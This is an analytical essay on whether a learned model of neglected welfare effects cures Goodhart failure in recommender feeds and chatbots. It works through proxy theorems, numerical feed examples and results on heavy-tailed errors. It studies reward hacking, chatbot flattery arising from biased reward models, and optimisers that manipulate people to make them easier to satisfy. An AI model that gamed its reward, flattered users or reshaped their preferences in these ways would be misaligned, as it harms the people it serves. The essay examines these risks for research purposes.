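# Whether a Model of Neglected Welfare Effects Solves Goodhart Failure or Relocates It

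## The proposal, the objection and the terms of the dispute

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. AI researchers now use his name for a wider problem, which is that a system that maximizes one number tends to damage whatever the number was meant to represent. One proposed fix is to give the system a second, learned model that predicts the effects the number leaves out. People disagree about whether this solves the problem or only moves it, and a video feed is a simple way to see why.

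A video feed might pick each clip to maximise the minutes a person watches. The company would log every minute, but not whether the viewer slept, felt worse afterwards or stopped seeing friends. Something close to this feed has existed. In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) recounts how Cristos Goodrow, an engineer at YouTube, urged the company's leaders to stop measuring success by video views, in an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time". Goodrow reasoned that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video, which left no need to measure happiness separately.

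The feed is an optimiser, a system that searches for actions that score high on a given objective. Watch time is its proxy, the measurable quantity it optimises in place of what people want. True utility is how good the outcome is by the standard the proxy stands in for, which here is roughly whether the time was good for the person who spent it. Sleep, mood and friendships are neglected welfare variables, which matter to people's lives and are affected by the feed but do not appear in its objective. A welfare model is a learned predictor of such variables, trained on surveys, ratings or measured outcomes. Optimisation pressure is how hard the system searches for a high proxy score, for instance how many candidate clips it compares before showing one. A Goodhart failure occurs when more optimisation pressure stops improving true utility, or lowers it.

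### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It starts from a regulator with a goal G, which assigns a value to every state of the world. The regulator knows too little to act on G directly, so it keeps only the states where a proxy M exceeds some threshold. A higher threshold means stronger optimization pressure.

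Regressional Goodhart requires only a noisy measure. In the simple model, M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed. A clip may top the watch-time ranking because it is good, or because several viewers fell asleep while their phones kept playing, and the highest-ranked clips are usually there for both kinds of reason. If quality and noise vary equally from clip to clip, a clip three points above average in watch time is on average only one and a half points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this gap as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards typical values, removes the predictable shortfall as long as its assumptions hold.

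In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated in the data, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. People who enjoy a video tend to finish it, so minutes watched track enjoyment in the logs. If the company then switches on autoplay, minutes watched go up but enjoyment does not, because autoplay produces the extra minutes.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range where anyone has observed the relationship between the measure and the goal. Among people who watch for twenty minutes to an hour a day, those who watch more may well enjoy themselves more, but at five hours a day, extra viewing cuts into sleep. The fitted relationship may have been too simple, leaving out terms that hardly matter in ordinary data but dominate at the extremes. Or the world may follow different rules beyond some boundary, so that even a correct account of the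 ordinary range misleads.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. For example, when video makers learn that the feed rewards watch time, they pad their videos and save the promised moment for the last ten seconds.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rough guide, that the four kinds tend to appear in this order as optimisation power grows. The order matters for testing because a trial at low optimisation pressure can show no problem even when extremal and adversarial errors would appear at higher pressure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the original law was about the regressional kind. With normally distributed noise, true utility keeps rising with the proxy, though more slowly than the score suggests, so regressional error alone never produces a Goodhart failure.

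### The hope

The case for a welfare model starts from the feed's objective, which counts viewing time but not lost sleep. A clip that keeps someone watching for six more minutes at two in the morning counts as six minutes gained, whatever the viewer's next day is like, so the feed will trade sleep for viewing time whenever it can. A theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, an optimiser with an incomplete objective depletes what the objective omits. If omission is the fault, the remedy is to measure sleep, mood and friendship, train a model to predict them, and add the predictions to the objective at a fair weight, so that the six minutes have to be worth more than the lost sleep. On this view, more optimisation then becomes welcome, because the feed will search as hard for clips that leave people rested as it now does for clips that keep them watching.

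Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make a similar diagnosis of chatbots. Developers train a chatbot against a reward model, a learned function that scores its outputs and serves as the training objective. They fit the reward model largely to people's immediate judgements of individual replies. Drawing on existing studies, Denton and colleagues cover four areas, which are cognitive capacity, social health, emotional well-being, and identity and agency. In each, they contrast a benefit that people notice at once with a harm that may build up slowly. For example, a chatbot may help someone finish a task now while their own skill fades. They want developers to turn long-run evidence into training objectives, but they concede that this is far off. Measuring and optimising recommender systems for long-term well-being "remains an open challenge", and it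 is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of a model.

Some engineering experience supports this hope. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe how platforms fought clickbait, first with hand-made measures such as the time a person spends on a page before coming back, and later with classifiers trained on examples labelled by people. The classifiers did better, but spotting a misleading headline is much easier than telling how somebody's life is going.

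*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) came closer to a welfare model for video. About 13 annotators watched each of 61,046 clips and reported which of 27 emotions it evoked most strongly. For a second dataset of 26,670 videos, annotators ranked clips by pleasantness. Video models trained on these data predicted viewers' responses with what the researchers call surprising reliability. But the clips in the emotion dataset last 14 seconds on average and have no sound, and the labels record how people felt while watching, not how the videos affected their sleep or friendships. The researchers discourage deployment because their annotators may not represent other cultures or any particular individual.

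### Two proposals

Stray's 2020 paper is the fullest early statement of the idea for commercial systems. He proposes that companies include measures of community well-being in the objectives of their algorithms and of the teams that build them. A company would identify the community its system affects, choose a well-being metric with its involvement, and judge the product team by that metric. The team could then write the metric into the algorithm's objective function or use it to evaluate other design changes. The company would then check how people were actually affected and adjust, and it would be transparent throughout. Suitable metrics already exist in public policy. One is a single survey question on which people rate their satisfaction with life as a whole from 0 to 10. Another is the OECD's Better Life Index, whose indicators range from housing costs to whether people feel safe walking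 alone at night.

Stray argues that giving users better controls is not enough, because most people leave settings at their defaults, and choices that suit each person separately can still add up to a bad result for everyone. He cites two precedents for his proposal. YouTube began using satisfaction surveys around 2015, and Facebook started in 2018 to favour posts that it predicted would lead to "meaningful social interactions". Neither company had published how the changes affected people's well-being. Stray notes that in Facebook's case those effects happen outside users' interactions with the platform, where the system does not observe them.

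Stray anticipated the Goodhart problem and lists gaming among the difficulties. A companion essay, Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, acknowledges that optimising survey responses alone will probably fail in predictable ways. Stray's main remedy is to keep monitoring the metric and replace it when it fails. That can work only if somebody notices the failure in time, which requires information about people's lives from a source other than the metric being optimised.

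In a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots that give personal advice. They ask providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that targets long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule it at any time. Follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation would be used first to evaluate the assistant and later, where researchers have validated them, to train it.

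They describe three training signals, from least to most expensive. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third compares whole conversations by their outcomes, such as how much regret people report afterwards.

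The value model is in effect a welfare model. Anderson and colleagues suggest using it for potential-based shaping, which turns one late reward into many small early ones. If Φ(s) is the predicted outcome at stage s of a conversation, moving from s to s′ earns an extra reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Over a whole conversation these differences cancel, leaving only the final prediction minus the initial one. The final prediction is fixed at zero by convention, so the choice of replies cannot change the total extra reward, and the best policy is the same as it was without shaping. Errors in Φ can therefore slow learning but cannot make a bad policy optimal. An error in the outcome measure can still do so, and Anderson and colleagues say that shaping does not help with specifying the objective.

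They also answer four objections:

- **Ordinary preference training is the right default, and a well-being objective would make assistants intrusive.** They would leave the default alone and add a mode beside it.
- **Long-run outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure.** They accept the difficulty, ask for minimal data given by choice, and point out that engagement metrics already shape long-run outcomes without any audit.
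- **The project is paternalistic.** Their answer is user choice, stated reasons and the power to override, though they admit that defaults and labels still steer people.
- **Better product design would be enough.** They reply that a model trained for approval will keep pulling against any interface built on top of it.

The list does not include the objection that an assistant might learn to raise the well-being score without raising well-being. The paper discusses reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a training signal, but as a fault of the engagement and helpfulness proxies in use today.

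### The objection

If the company adds its welfare model, the feed's objective changes from watch time, M, to M + λŴ, where Ŵ is the model's prediction of the viewer's actual welfare, W, and λ is the weight on that prediction. The feed calculates Ŵ from clicks, pauses, past survey answers and the content of the clip, not from W itself, so the new objective is another proxy. It may be a much better one, but the feed will now favour clips partly because they improve welfare and partly because the model overestimates how much they do. Manheim and Garrabrant use a single metric for simplicity, but they remark that using several metrics, or adding restrictions, leads to similar dynamics.

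All four mechanisms can return. The clips with the highest predicted mood score well partly because of noise in the surveys. A model that has learned that cheerful people watch wedding videos may recommend them to miserable people. As the search widens, it turns up clips unlike any in the training data, for which the model's predictions are unreliable. Producers find out which faces and songs the model rates as uplifting.

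Demski and Garrabrant state the worry more bluntly: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They apply this even to a system that correctly locates value in humans, since it might change them to make them easier to satisfy. Their example is a drug that leaves people wanting only the drug. A milder case would be a feed that lowers viewers' expectations of an evening until they report being satisfied with it.

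Problems have already moved in this way in recommender systems. Stray and colleagues observe that platforms' switch from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent in the app may have reduced clickbait but could have increased addiction, which is harder to quantify.

A separate objection would apply even if the predictor were perfect. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue for AI that helps people flourish, but hold that flourishing is too plural to fit into a single reward signal. If they are right, any Ŵ leaves something out, so using one introduces a new source of error without eliminating the old problem of omission.

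The objection shows that the welfare model's output is a proxy, but not that this proxy will fail under the optimization pressure applied in practice. Whether it will fail depends on how wrong the model is about the clips the feed selects. The model's average error on a random test set can be a poor guide to this, because the feed does not select clips at random.

### Predicting welfare and valuing it

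So far Ŵ has been part of the objective. A company could instead train an accurate mood predictor and feed its output to the ranking system as an input, while the objective still counts only minutes. The system would then represent mood in detail but give it no value, and would learn to use the predictions in whatever way increases minutes. If lonely people at one in the morning stay longer for clips of somebody talking softly to the camera, the system can use a forecast of loneliness to keep them up, and more accurate forecasts make this worse.

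A field experiment shows how a recommender built for engagement can use data from a well-meant measure to increase engagement. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a large short-video platform in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and it began recommending more after they responded to the reminders. This recommender had no welfare model, and it learned about users' taste for celebrities. The figures also measure use of the app, so lost sleep is an inference.

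### Three uses and one test

Whether a welfare model helps depends a good deal on how its output is used. If the output is a term to maximise, as in M + λŴ, the feed's score rises with every increase in predicted welfare, whether or not actual welfare improves. Optimisation therefore pushes constantly towards exploiting the model's errors.

Predicted welfare (Ŵ) can serve as a floor, with the feed maximising watch time among clips whose Ŵ is above some minimum. Choosing clips with Ŵ further above the minimum then brings no gain. Clips that hold attention and that the model wrongly lets through can still raise watch time, so the errors that matter are those near the minimum. Anderson and colleagues want a similar constraint in training, with explicit bounds on manipulation and unjustified agreement.

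The model can also be a monitor that people read but the algorithm never receives. This protects the model best, though the protection weakens if managers use the reading to decide what to launch. Goodrow recalled that in 2016 YouTube's engineers found around 150 small changes that each added a little watch time. If a company kept only the changes that raised its welfare monitor's reading, its staff would be optimising that reading even though the algorithm never received it.

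One can compare these uses by increasing the optimisation pressure on a system with a welfare model and tracking true utility. The model has solved the Goodhart failure if true utility keeps rising, and has relocated it if true utility peaks and then falls for a new reason. If replacing Ŵ with W at the same pressure would remove the fall, the model's errors caused it; otherwise, the objective still omits something and the original failure remains.

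In the intermediate case, failure remains but is smaller or comes later. This case also includes a curve that levels off without falling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that which version holds depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur.

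The middle case can be very useful. Suppose true utility peaks at 100 candidate clips per choice without the welfare model and at 10,000 with it. A company that never compares more than 5,000 clips would avoid the failure, but the failure would return if faster computers led the company to compare more than 10,000.

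## What happens to variables the objective leaves out

The hope for a welfare model rests on a theorem about what an optimiser does to variables its objective omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the theorem for a case where a person builds a powerful robot but can tell it only part of what they want. The robot stands for any optimiser, and the paper's worked example is a content feed.

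### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call attributes. Each measures something the person cares about. True utility, U, increases whenever any of the L attributes increases. The proxy also increases with each attribute it includes, but it includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The remaining attributes are "unmentioned".

The robot cannot raise every attribute at once, because the attributes compete for limited resources. A constraint function gives the resources each state requires, and the robot can reach only states that require no more than it has. Raising any attribute takes more resources, so more sleep leaves less for viewing. Each attribute also has a lower bound, its worst possible value, such as zero hours for sleep.

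The robot starts in some state and gradually moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route, so their results apply to any search algorithm that works this way. However, the results describe only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes.

Theorem 1 is that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose a feed scored on watch time alone has settled on a state in which viewers still sleep six hours. Cutting their sleep by a few minutes would free some of the budget without changing the score, which does not depend on sleep. Using the freed budget to increase watch time slightly would then raise the score, so the feed cannot have settled. The same argument works for any unmentioned attribute above its lower bound.

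In this argument, the feed reduces viewers' sleep because sleep uses up something that could go to viewing, not because tiredness itself benefits the feed. Most of the result comes from assuming this tradeoff, as a referee complained in the NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). The referee said that the requirement that utility and cost rise with every attribute was "doing a lot of work", and that a hasty reader might think the theorems deeper than they are. Another referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences at all. The conference accepted the paper partly because it formalized a piece of widely accepted lore.

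Theorem 1 also leaves open whether the person ends up worse off. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a simple case in which they do not. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, who asks only for the attic and the bedroom. The robot may well skip the kitchen, but no change that raises its score can leave the owner worse off, because the change adds at least 1 and losing the kitchen subtracts at most 1. If the kitchen were worth 3, a change that raised the score could leave the owner worse off. A robot that switched from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the other two rooms would raise its score from 0 to 2 but cut the owner's benefit from 3 to 2.

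### The feed in numbers

The feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, representing the user's finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The feed starts from a chronological or random ranking, with diversity and well-being high. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find an eventual loss in true utility whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

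Suppose every lower bound is zero and the proxy is the sum of k attributes. By Theorem 1, the other attributes eventually fall to zero, which leaves the whole budget of 100 for those k. Their sum is largest when each equals 10/√k, which gives a total of 10√k. True utility is also 10√k, because the other attributes are all zero.

Suppose the feed starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), where the numbers are revenue, quality, diversity and well-being, in that order. The squares add up to 80, so the state is feasible, and its total value is 16.

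| Attributes in the proxy | Final state | True utility | Change from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | −6 |
| Revenue and quality | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | −1.9 |
| Revenue, quality and well-being | (5.8, 5.8, 0, 5.8) | 17.3 | +1.3 |
| All four | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | +4 |

Proxies with one or two attributes do harm, but those with three or four help. Adding a correctly measured variable therefore works here, even though the proxy in the third row still omits diversity.

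The route matters too. Suppose the proxy consists of revenue and quality, and the feed raises both in step. At first it can use the spare budget, which lifts true utility from 16 to 19.5 without lowering any attribute. After that, it has to take equally from diversity and well-being. True utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls, slowly at first. When revenue and quality reach 7 and diversity and well-being are down to 1, true utility is back to 16 and the proxy is at 14. The proxy can rise only to 14.1, so true utility drops below its starting value only in the last one per cent of the proxy's growth.

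Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain this pattern through what they call sensitivity, the utility an attribute yields per unit of resource. With a sum-of-squares budget, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). It starts at 1/4 for revenue and quality but only 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources towards the proxy raises utility. Once all four attributes are at 5, every further move loses more utility than it gains.

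Whether a proxy does harm also depends on the starting state. A feed at (2, 2, 2, 2), worth 8, would gain even from optimising revenue alone. A feed already at (5, 5, 5, 5) would lose 2.7 points by optimising any three attributes. The same welfare term could thus improve a feed that neglects welfare but damage a well-balanced one that had not been strongly optimised before.

### When the loss has no limit

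With lower bounds at zero, no proxy of this type can push true utility below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage is unlimited. The condition ignores the lower bounds and requires that, for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u form a compact set. In ordinary space, a compact set is bounded and contains its own edges, so pushing any attribute far enough up or down eventually violates the resource constraint or lowers utility below u.

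They prove that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous. Here, a proxy is dangerous if, for any level of utility and any attribute the proxy omits, optimising the proxy takes true utility to that level or below when the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

*Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 article by the philosopher Sven Neth in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, gives an example. A world has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and true utility is x + y. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. With a lower bound of zero on beauty, the optimiser ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. If beauty can instead fall as far as −10, happiness rises by less than a tenth of a point, to 4.32, and true utility drops to −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, true utility would end near −96, because happiness can never pass 4.33 however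 low beauty falls.

Neth also gives a case in which compactness fails but optimising the proxy does no harm. True utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Trading one unit of x for one unit of y raises true utility by one at every level, so the optimiser can keep reducing x for ever and true utility will keep rising. Likewise, if viewing were always worth more than the sleep it replaced, leaving sleep out of the objective would be harmless.

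Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, along with some technical conditions, it is sufficient for compactness that each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, just as the fifth hour of viewing adds less to an evening than the first. The referee who objected to the monotonicity assumptions restated the theorems in prose, where they sound close to truisms, and could not decide whether that counted for or against the paper. For the dispute over welfare models, it counts mildly in favour, because the result probably does not depend on unusual assumptions.

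### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth agrees that optimising an incomplete proxy tends to end badly but argues that compactness is the wrong explanation because it is too weak. It guarantees harm only if some lower bound is low enough, and actual lower bounds may not be. The happiness and beauty example satisfies compactness, but if the lower bound is zero and the optimiser starts at (2, 2), the value rises from 4 to 4.25, a slight improvement.

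The compactness assumption is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states the same way but always lies between 0 and 1. Every feasible state, however ugly, then has a utility of at least 0, so the set of such states is unbounded and therefore not compact. The optimiser still drives beauty to its minimum and misses the best state, so a theory of this failure should also cover utility functions with a lower bound.

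Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. The optimiser drives all unmentioned features to their minimums, so it cannot reach the best outcome when this condition holds. In the example, the best state is (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64. Beauty is well above zero there, so Minimal Balance holds, and the optimiser ends with a true utility of only 4.25.

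Optimising the proxy can miss the best outcome and still improve on the starting state, as it does from (2, 2). Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance, which compares the outcome with the starting state. It requires that the proxy omit some feature that starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum be worse than the starting state. The condition holds from (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2), which is worth 4. When the condition holds, fully optimising the proxy is certain to leave things worse than they were at the start.

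Actual Balance guarantees harm but is not necessary for it. The feed that starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with revenue and quality in the proxy, is a counterexample. A state with no well-being can still be worth 17.3 if the other three attributes are high, and the same is true of diversity, so Actual Balance fails. But the feed's value still falls from 16 to 14.1 because it loses well-being and diversity together. Neth's condition tests features one at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from several moderate losses combined.

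These conditions require less of a measure of welfare than compactness does. Compactness depends on how much better one state is than another, while Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance only a view about which states are best. People can often tell that a month of bad sleep has left them worse off without being able to say how much worse.

Neth defends Actual Balance on the grounds that present arrangements, though far from ideal, usually exist for some reason, so wiping out everything unmeasured would make things worse. That seems right for a school or a research department. It is less obvious for a feed that has maximised watch time for years, because some neglected variables may already be close to their minimum. If so, the feed has less left to destroy and more to gain from a welfare term.

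### The price of measuring more

Neth turns the two comparisons into measures of loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest achievable true utility minus the true utility of the state the optimiser reaches. In the two-feature example, it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the final state. It is 1.75 when the optimiser starts from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, when it starts from (2, 2).

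Ideal loss also shows what better measurement is worth to a company. The company should find and maximise true utility if doing so costs no more than the ideal loss, in the same units. A feed that optimises revenue and quality falls 5.9 points short of the best state. Adding well-being to the objective recovers 3.2 of those points, and adding diversity as well recovers the remaining 2.7.

Paying may not be possible, however, and Neth presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants to act by maximising something. A broad utility function responds to many features of the world and could plausibly capture what people value, but nobody can write it down. A narrow one is easy to write down and fails under optimisation. Letting a machine learn people's preferences is no way out in Neth's view, because it looks no easier than building a good proxy by hand. (Both papers discuss remedies, mostly ways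 of revising the proxy or stopping in time.)

A welfare model is meant to get past this dilemma by learning the function that nobody can write down. Whether the learned function counts as broad depends on how closely it follows people's lives, which Neth's framework does not settle. The framework does show how much there is to gain, since each correctly measured attribute that enters the feed's objective at the right weight closes part of the gap.

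### Weights

Choosing the right weight is hard, and managers face the same problem when they pay staff by results. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* notes that a firm can in theory stop employees from neglecting unmeasured tasks by adding metrics, but it must then find a way to measure every task and decide how much each should count.

In the feed example, suppose the company adds well-being to revenue and quality with weight λ, where the true value is 1. The final true utility is 10(2 + λ)/√(2 + λ²). At λ = 1 this is 17.3, as before. The feed improves on its starting utility of 16 only if λ is between about 0.3 and 2.2. If λ is above 4, the feed ends below 14.1, which is worse than if the company had never added well-being. So much effort then goes into well-being that revenue and quality suffer, and diversity is still at zero.

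*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. It considers proxies that leave out nothing people care about and rise with every attribute, but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy still leads the optimiser to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. But the frontier can contain very bad states. The paper shows that if people value some point on the frontier at only η, then optimising some proxy of this kind lowers true utility to η or below.

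Their illustration is an automated restaurant manager whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. For some trade-off between the two, its best plan is to serve as many meals as the budget allows and give up satisfaction entirely. In the four-attribute feed, the worst points on the frontier put everything into one attribute and are worth 10. A proxy that includes every attribute can therefore lead to the same result as one that includes only revenue, if its weights are bad enough. If the proxy is a simple weighted sum that gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the other three attributes, the feed ends at 12.8.

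The theorem proves that such proxies exist, but as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, it gives no probability that training would produce one. The feed example tolerates moderate errors in the weights, since revenue can have up to about four times the weight of each other attribute before the complete proxy does worse than the starting state.

Chatbots are still a reason to take the problem seriously. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) analyse an AI agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality. The agent puts too much effort into an aspect if its weight in the reward exceeds its true importance. They apply this to flattery. If raters cannot easily tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward model will overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, even though both are in the score.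 A welfare term learned from similar ratings could inherit the same bias.

### Whether a partial addition can do harm

No company will measure everything at once, so it usually has to decide whether to add one variable while leaving others out. Suppose it can add well-being but not diversity. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if true utility is a simple sum and well-being has its correct weight, this cannot make the final state worse. Before the addition, diversity and well-being both end at their floors. Afterwards, diversity is still at its floor and cannot fall further, while the feed reaches the best mix of the other three variables. The old final state is still possible, so the new one is at least as good.

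The argument fails if the old objective happened to protect something that the new one does not. Suppose a feed must choose between a news report and a comedy clip. The report holds a viewer for 6 minutes, lowers their mood by 1 and leaves them better informed, which is worth 4. The clip holds them for 5 minutes and raises their mood by 1. If each minute is worth 1, the report is worth 9 and the clip 6. A feed that counts only minutes picks the report. If it also counts mood, measured perfectly and weighted correctly, the report scores 5 and the clip 6, so the feed picks the clip and the viewer loses 3 points of value. Neither objective included being informed, but the first one protected it because the more informative item also held the viewer longer. This cannot happen in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because every attribute there competes with every other.

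Economists know this as the problem of the second best. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* explains that, in markets, fixing one problem while others remain is not enough to raise welfare, and that one needs specific knowledge of how the parts affect each other. A company adding a mood term would need to know what else its watch-time objective had been supporting by accident.

Rewarding an agent for measured results can also do harm if the agent was already doing some good unprompted. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that teachers will drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage, with no reward for results, can be the best contract. The case for rewarding one activity weakens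 as the other activities competing for the agent's attention become harder to measure.

Wang and Huang's model allows a rough comparison with the feed. In the model, an agent's behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on goals it already shares with the people it serves. The comparison assumes that the two count equally and that each attribute grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, which reproduces the feed's budget of 100. True utility is 20 when no attribute is measured. Measuring one attribute correctly cuts it to 18.9, and measuring more raises it again, to 19.0 with two, 19.4 with three and 20 with all four.

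Which pattern applies depends on what the optimiser would do without the new term. A commercial feed that maximises watch time resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot, so adding some of the missing welfare effects to its objective should usually help. An editor, or a chatbot that training has already made fairly considerate, is more like the teacher. A single welfare score could crowd out their good conduct that nobody had thought to measure.

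### What the added variable has to be

The favourable results assume that nothing important is missing once the company has added its variables. Missing attributes fall to their minimum values however good the rest of the objective is, and the number of attributes that matter may grow faster than anyone can measure them. Wang and Huang argue this for AI agents that use tools, since each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 aspects of quality and twenty give at least 210, so an evaluation budget that doubles when the number of tools doubles covers a shrinking share. The size of the effect depends on how many pairs interact, but a chatbot that moves from answering questions to managing someone's calendar, money and messages affects more of that person's life.

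A company could try to avoid the list by adding one summary measure, such as overall life satisfaction, which should fall if any important part of life gets worse. Wang and Huang reject single scores, arguing that one number gives an agent one dimension of feedback and leaves the others uncontrolled. This seems too strict, because true utility is also a single number, and an optimiser that maximised it directly would neglect nothing that matters. A summary measure does harm only to the extent that it omits parts of life or weights them wrongly, though a monthly survey question could easily do both.

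The results also assume that the feed observes the added attribute without error. The table above puts well-being itself in the objective, but a real company would have only the prediction Ŵ. Neth points out that Theorem 1 requires only that the proxy rise with the features it depends on, whether or not people care about those features. Suppose the welfare term actually responds to how cheerful a viewer's comments are. The objective then includes cheerful comments but still leaves out well-being, so the feed will reduce well-being to get more cheerful comments wherever the two compete for resources.

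## What happens when the added variable is only an estimate

The welfare model's prediction can be written as M = G + error, where M is now the model's score for a clip and G is the clip's actual effect on the viewer's welfare. A feed that optimises this prediction selects clips with high M. Whether those clips also have high G depends less on the typical size of the error than on how often large errors occur, how large they get, and which clips they affect.

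### Errors that disappoint but do no harm

The simplest case is the regressional one, in which G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance and a mean of zero. A clip that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average. If G and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring clip out of 100 scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. The top clip out of 10,000 scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7. On average, the company gets half the value the model predicts, but it always gains by searching more clips.

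The shortfall does matter when the feed weighs welfare against viewing time. A feed that treats a predicted score of 4 as four points of welfare will give up almost four points' worth of viewing to gain only two points of welfare. The Bayesian correction that Demski and Garrabrant describe removes that mistake, in this case by halving every prediction.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result. Suppose the error is independent of G, G has no upper limit, and the chance of an error above x shrinks faster than any exponential as x grows, as it does for normal errors. Then raising the bar for M raises the average G of the selected options without limit.

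### Heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of stock-market returns, the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When a welfare model's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from an enormous error than from a good clip with a moderate error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a goal, G, that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, which is the borderline case, harder selection raises G until it reaches a plateau. If the error follows a power law, G rises as selection gets harder, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its average without selection.

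This happens because a high score barely distinguishes good clips from bad ones when the errors are heavy-tailed. To score above 10, a worthless clip needs an error above 10 and a perfect clip needs an error above 9. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the perfect clip is about 15,000 times as likely to score above 10. If they follow a power law whose density falls as x^−3.5, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and only 1.03 times as likely to score above 100. Among clips that score above 10, the worthless ones have a higher average score (16.7 against 16), because the higher the minimum a power-law error must exceed, the more it exceeds it by on average.

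El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selectivity from this. In their power-law setting, if M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all options, keeping fewer than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that shows one clip out of thousands keeps far less than 1%.

Kwa and colleagues prove the same return to the average for a wide class of heavy-tailed errors. They also show that, with such errors, a common penalty on how far training moves a chatbot from its starting behaviour fails to prevent it. In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into their paper, a reader objected that returning to the starting point is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that an independent error cannot cause a worse result. A feed could still end up worse off, because it would have lost viewing time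 without producing the predicted welfare.

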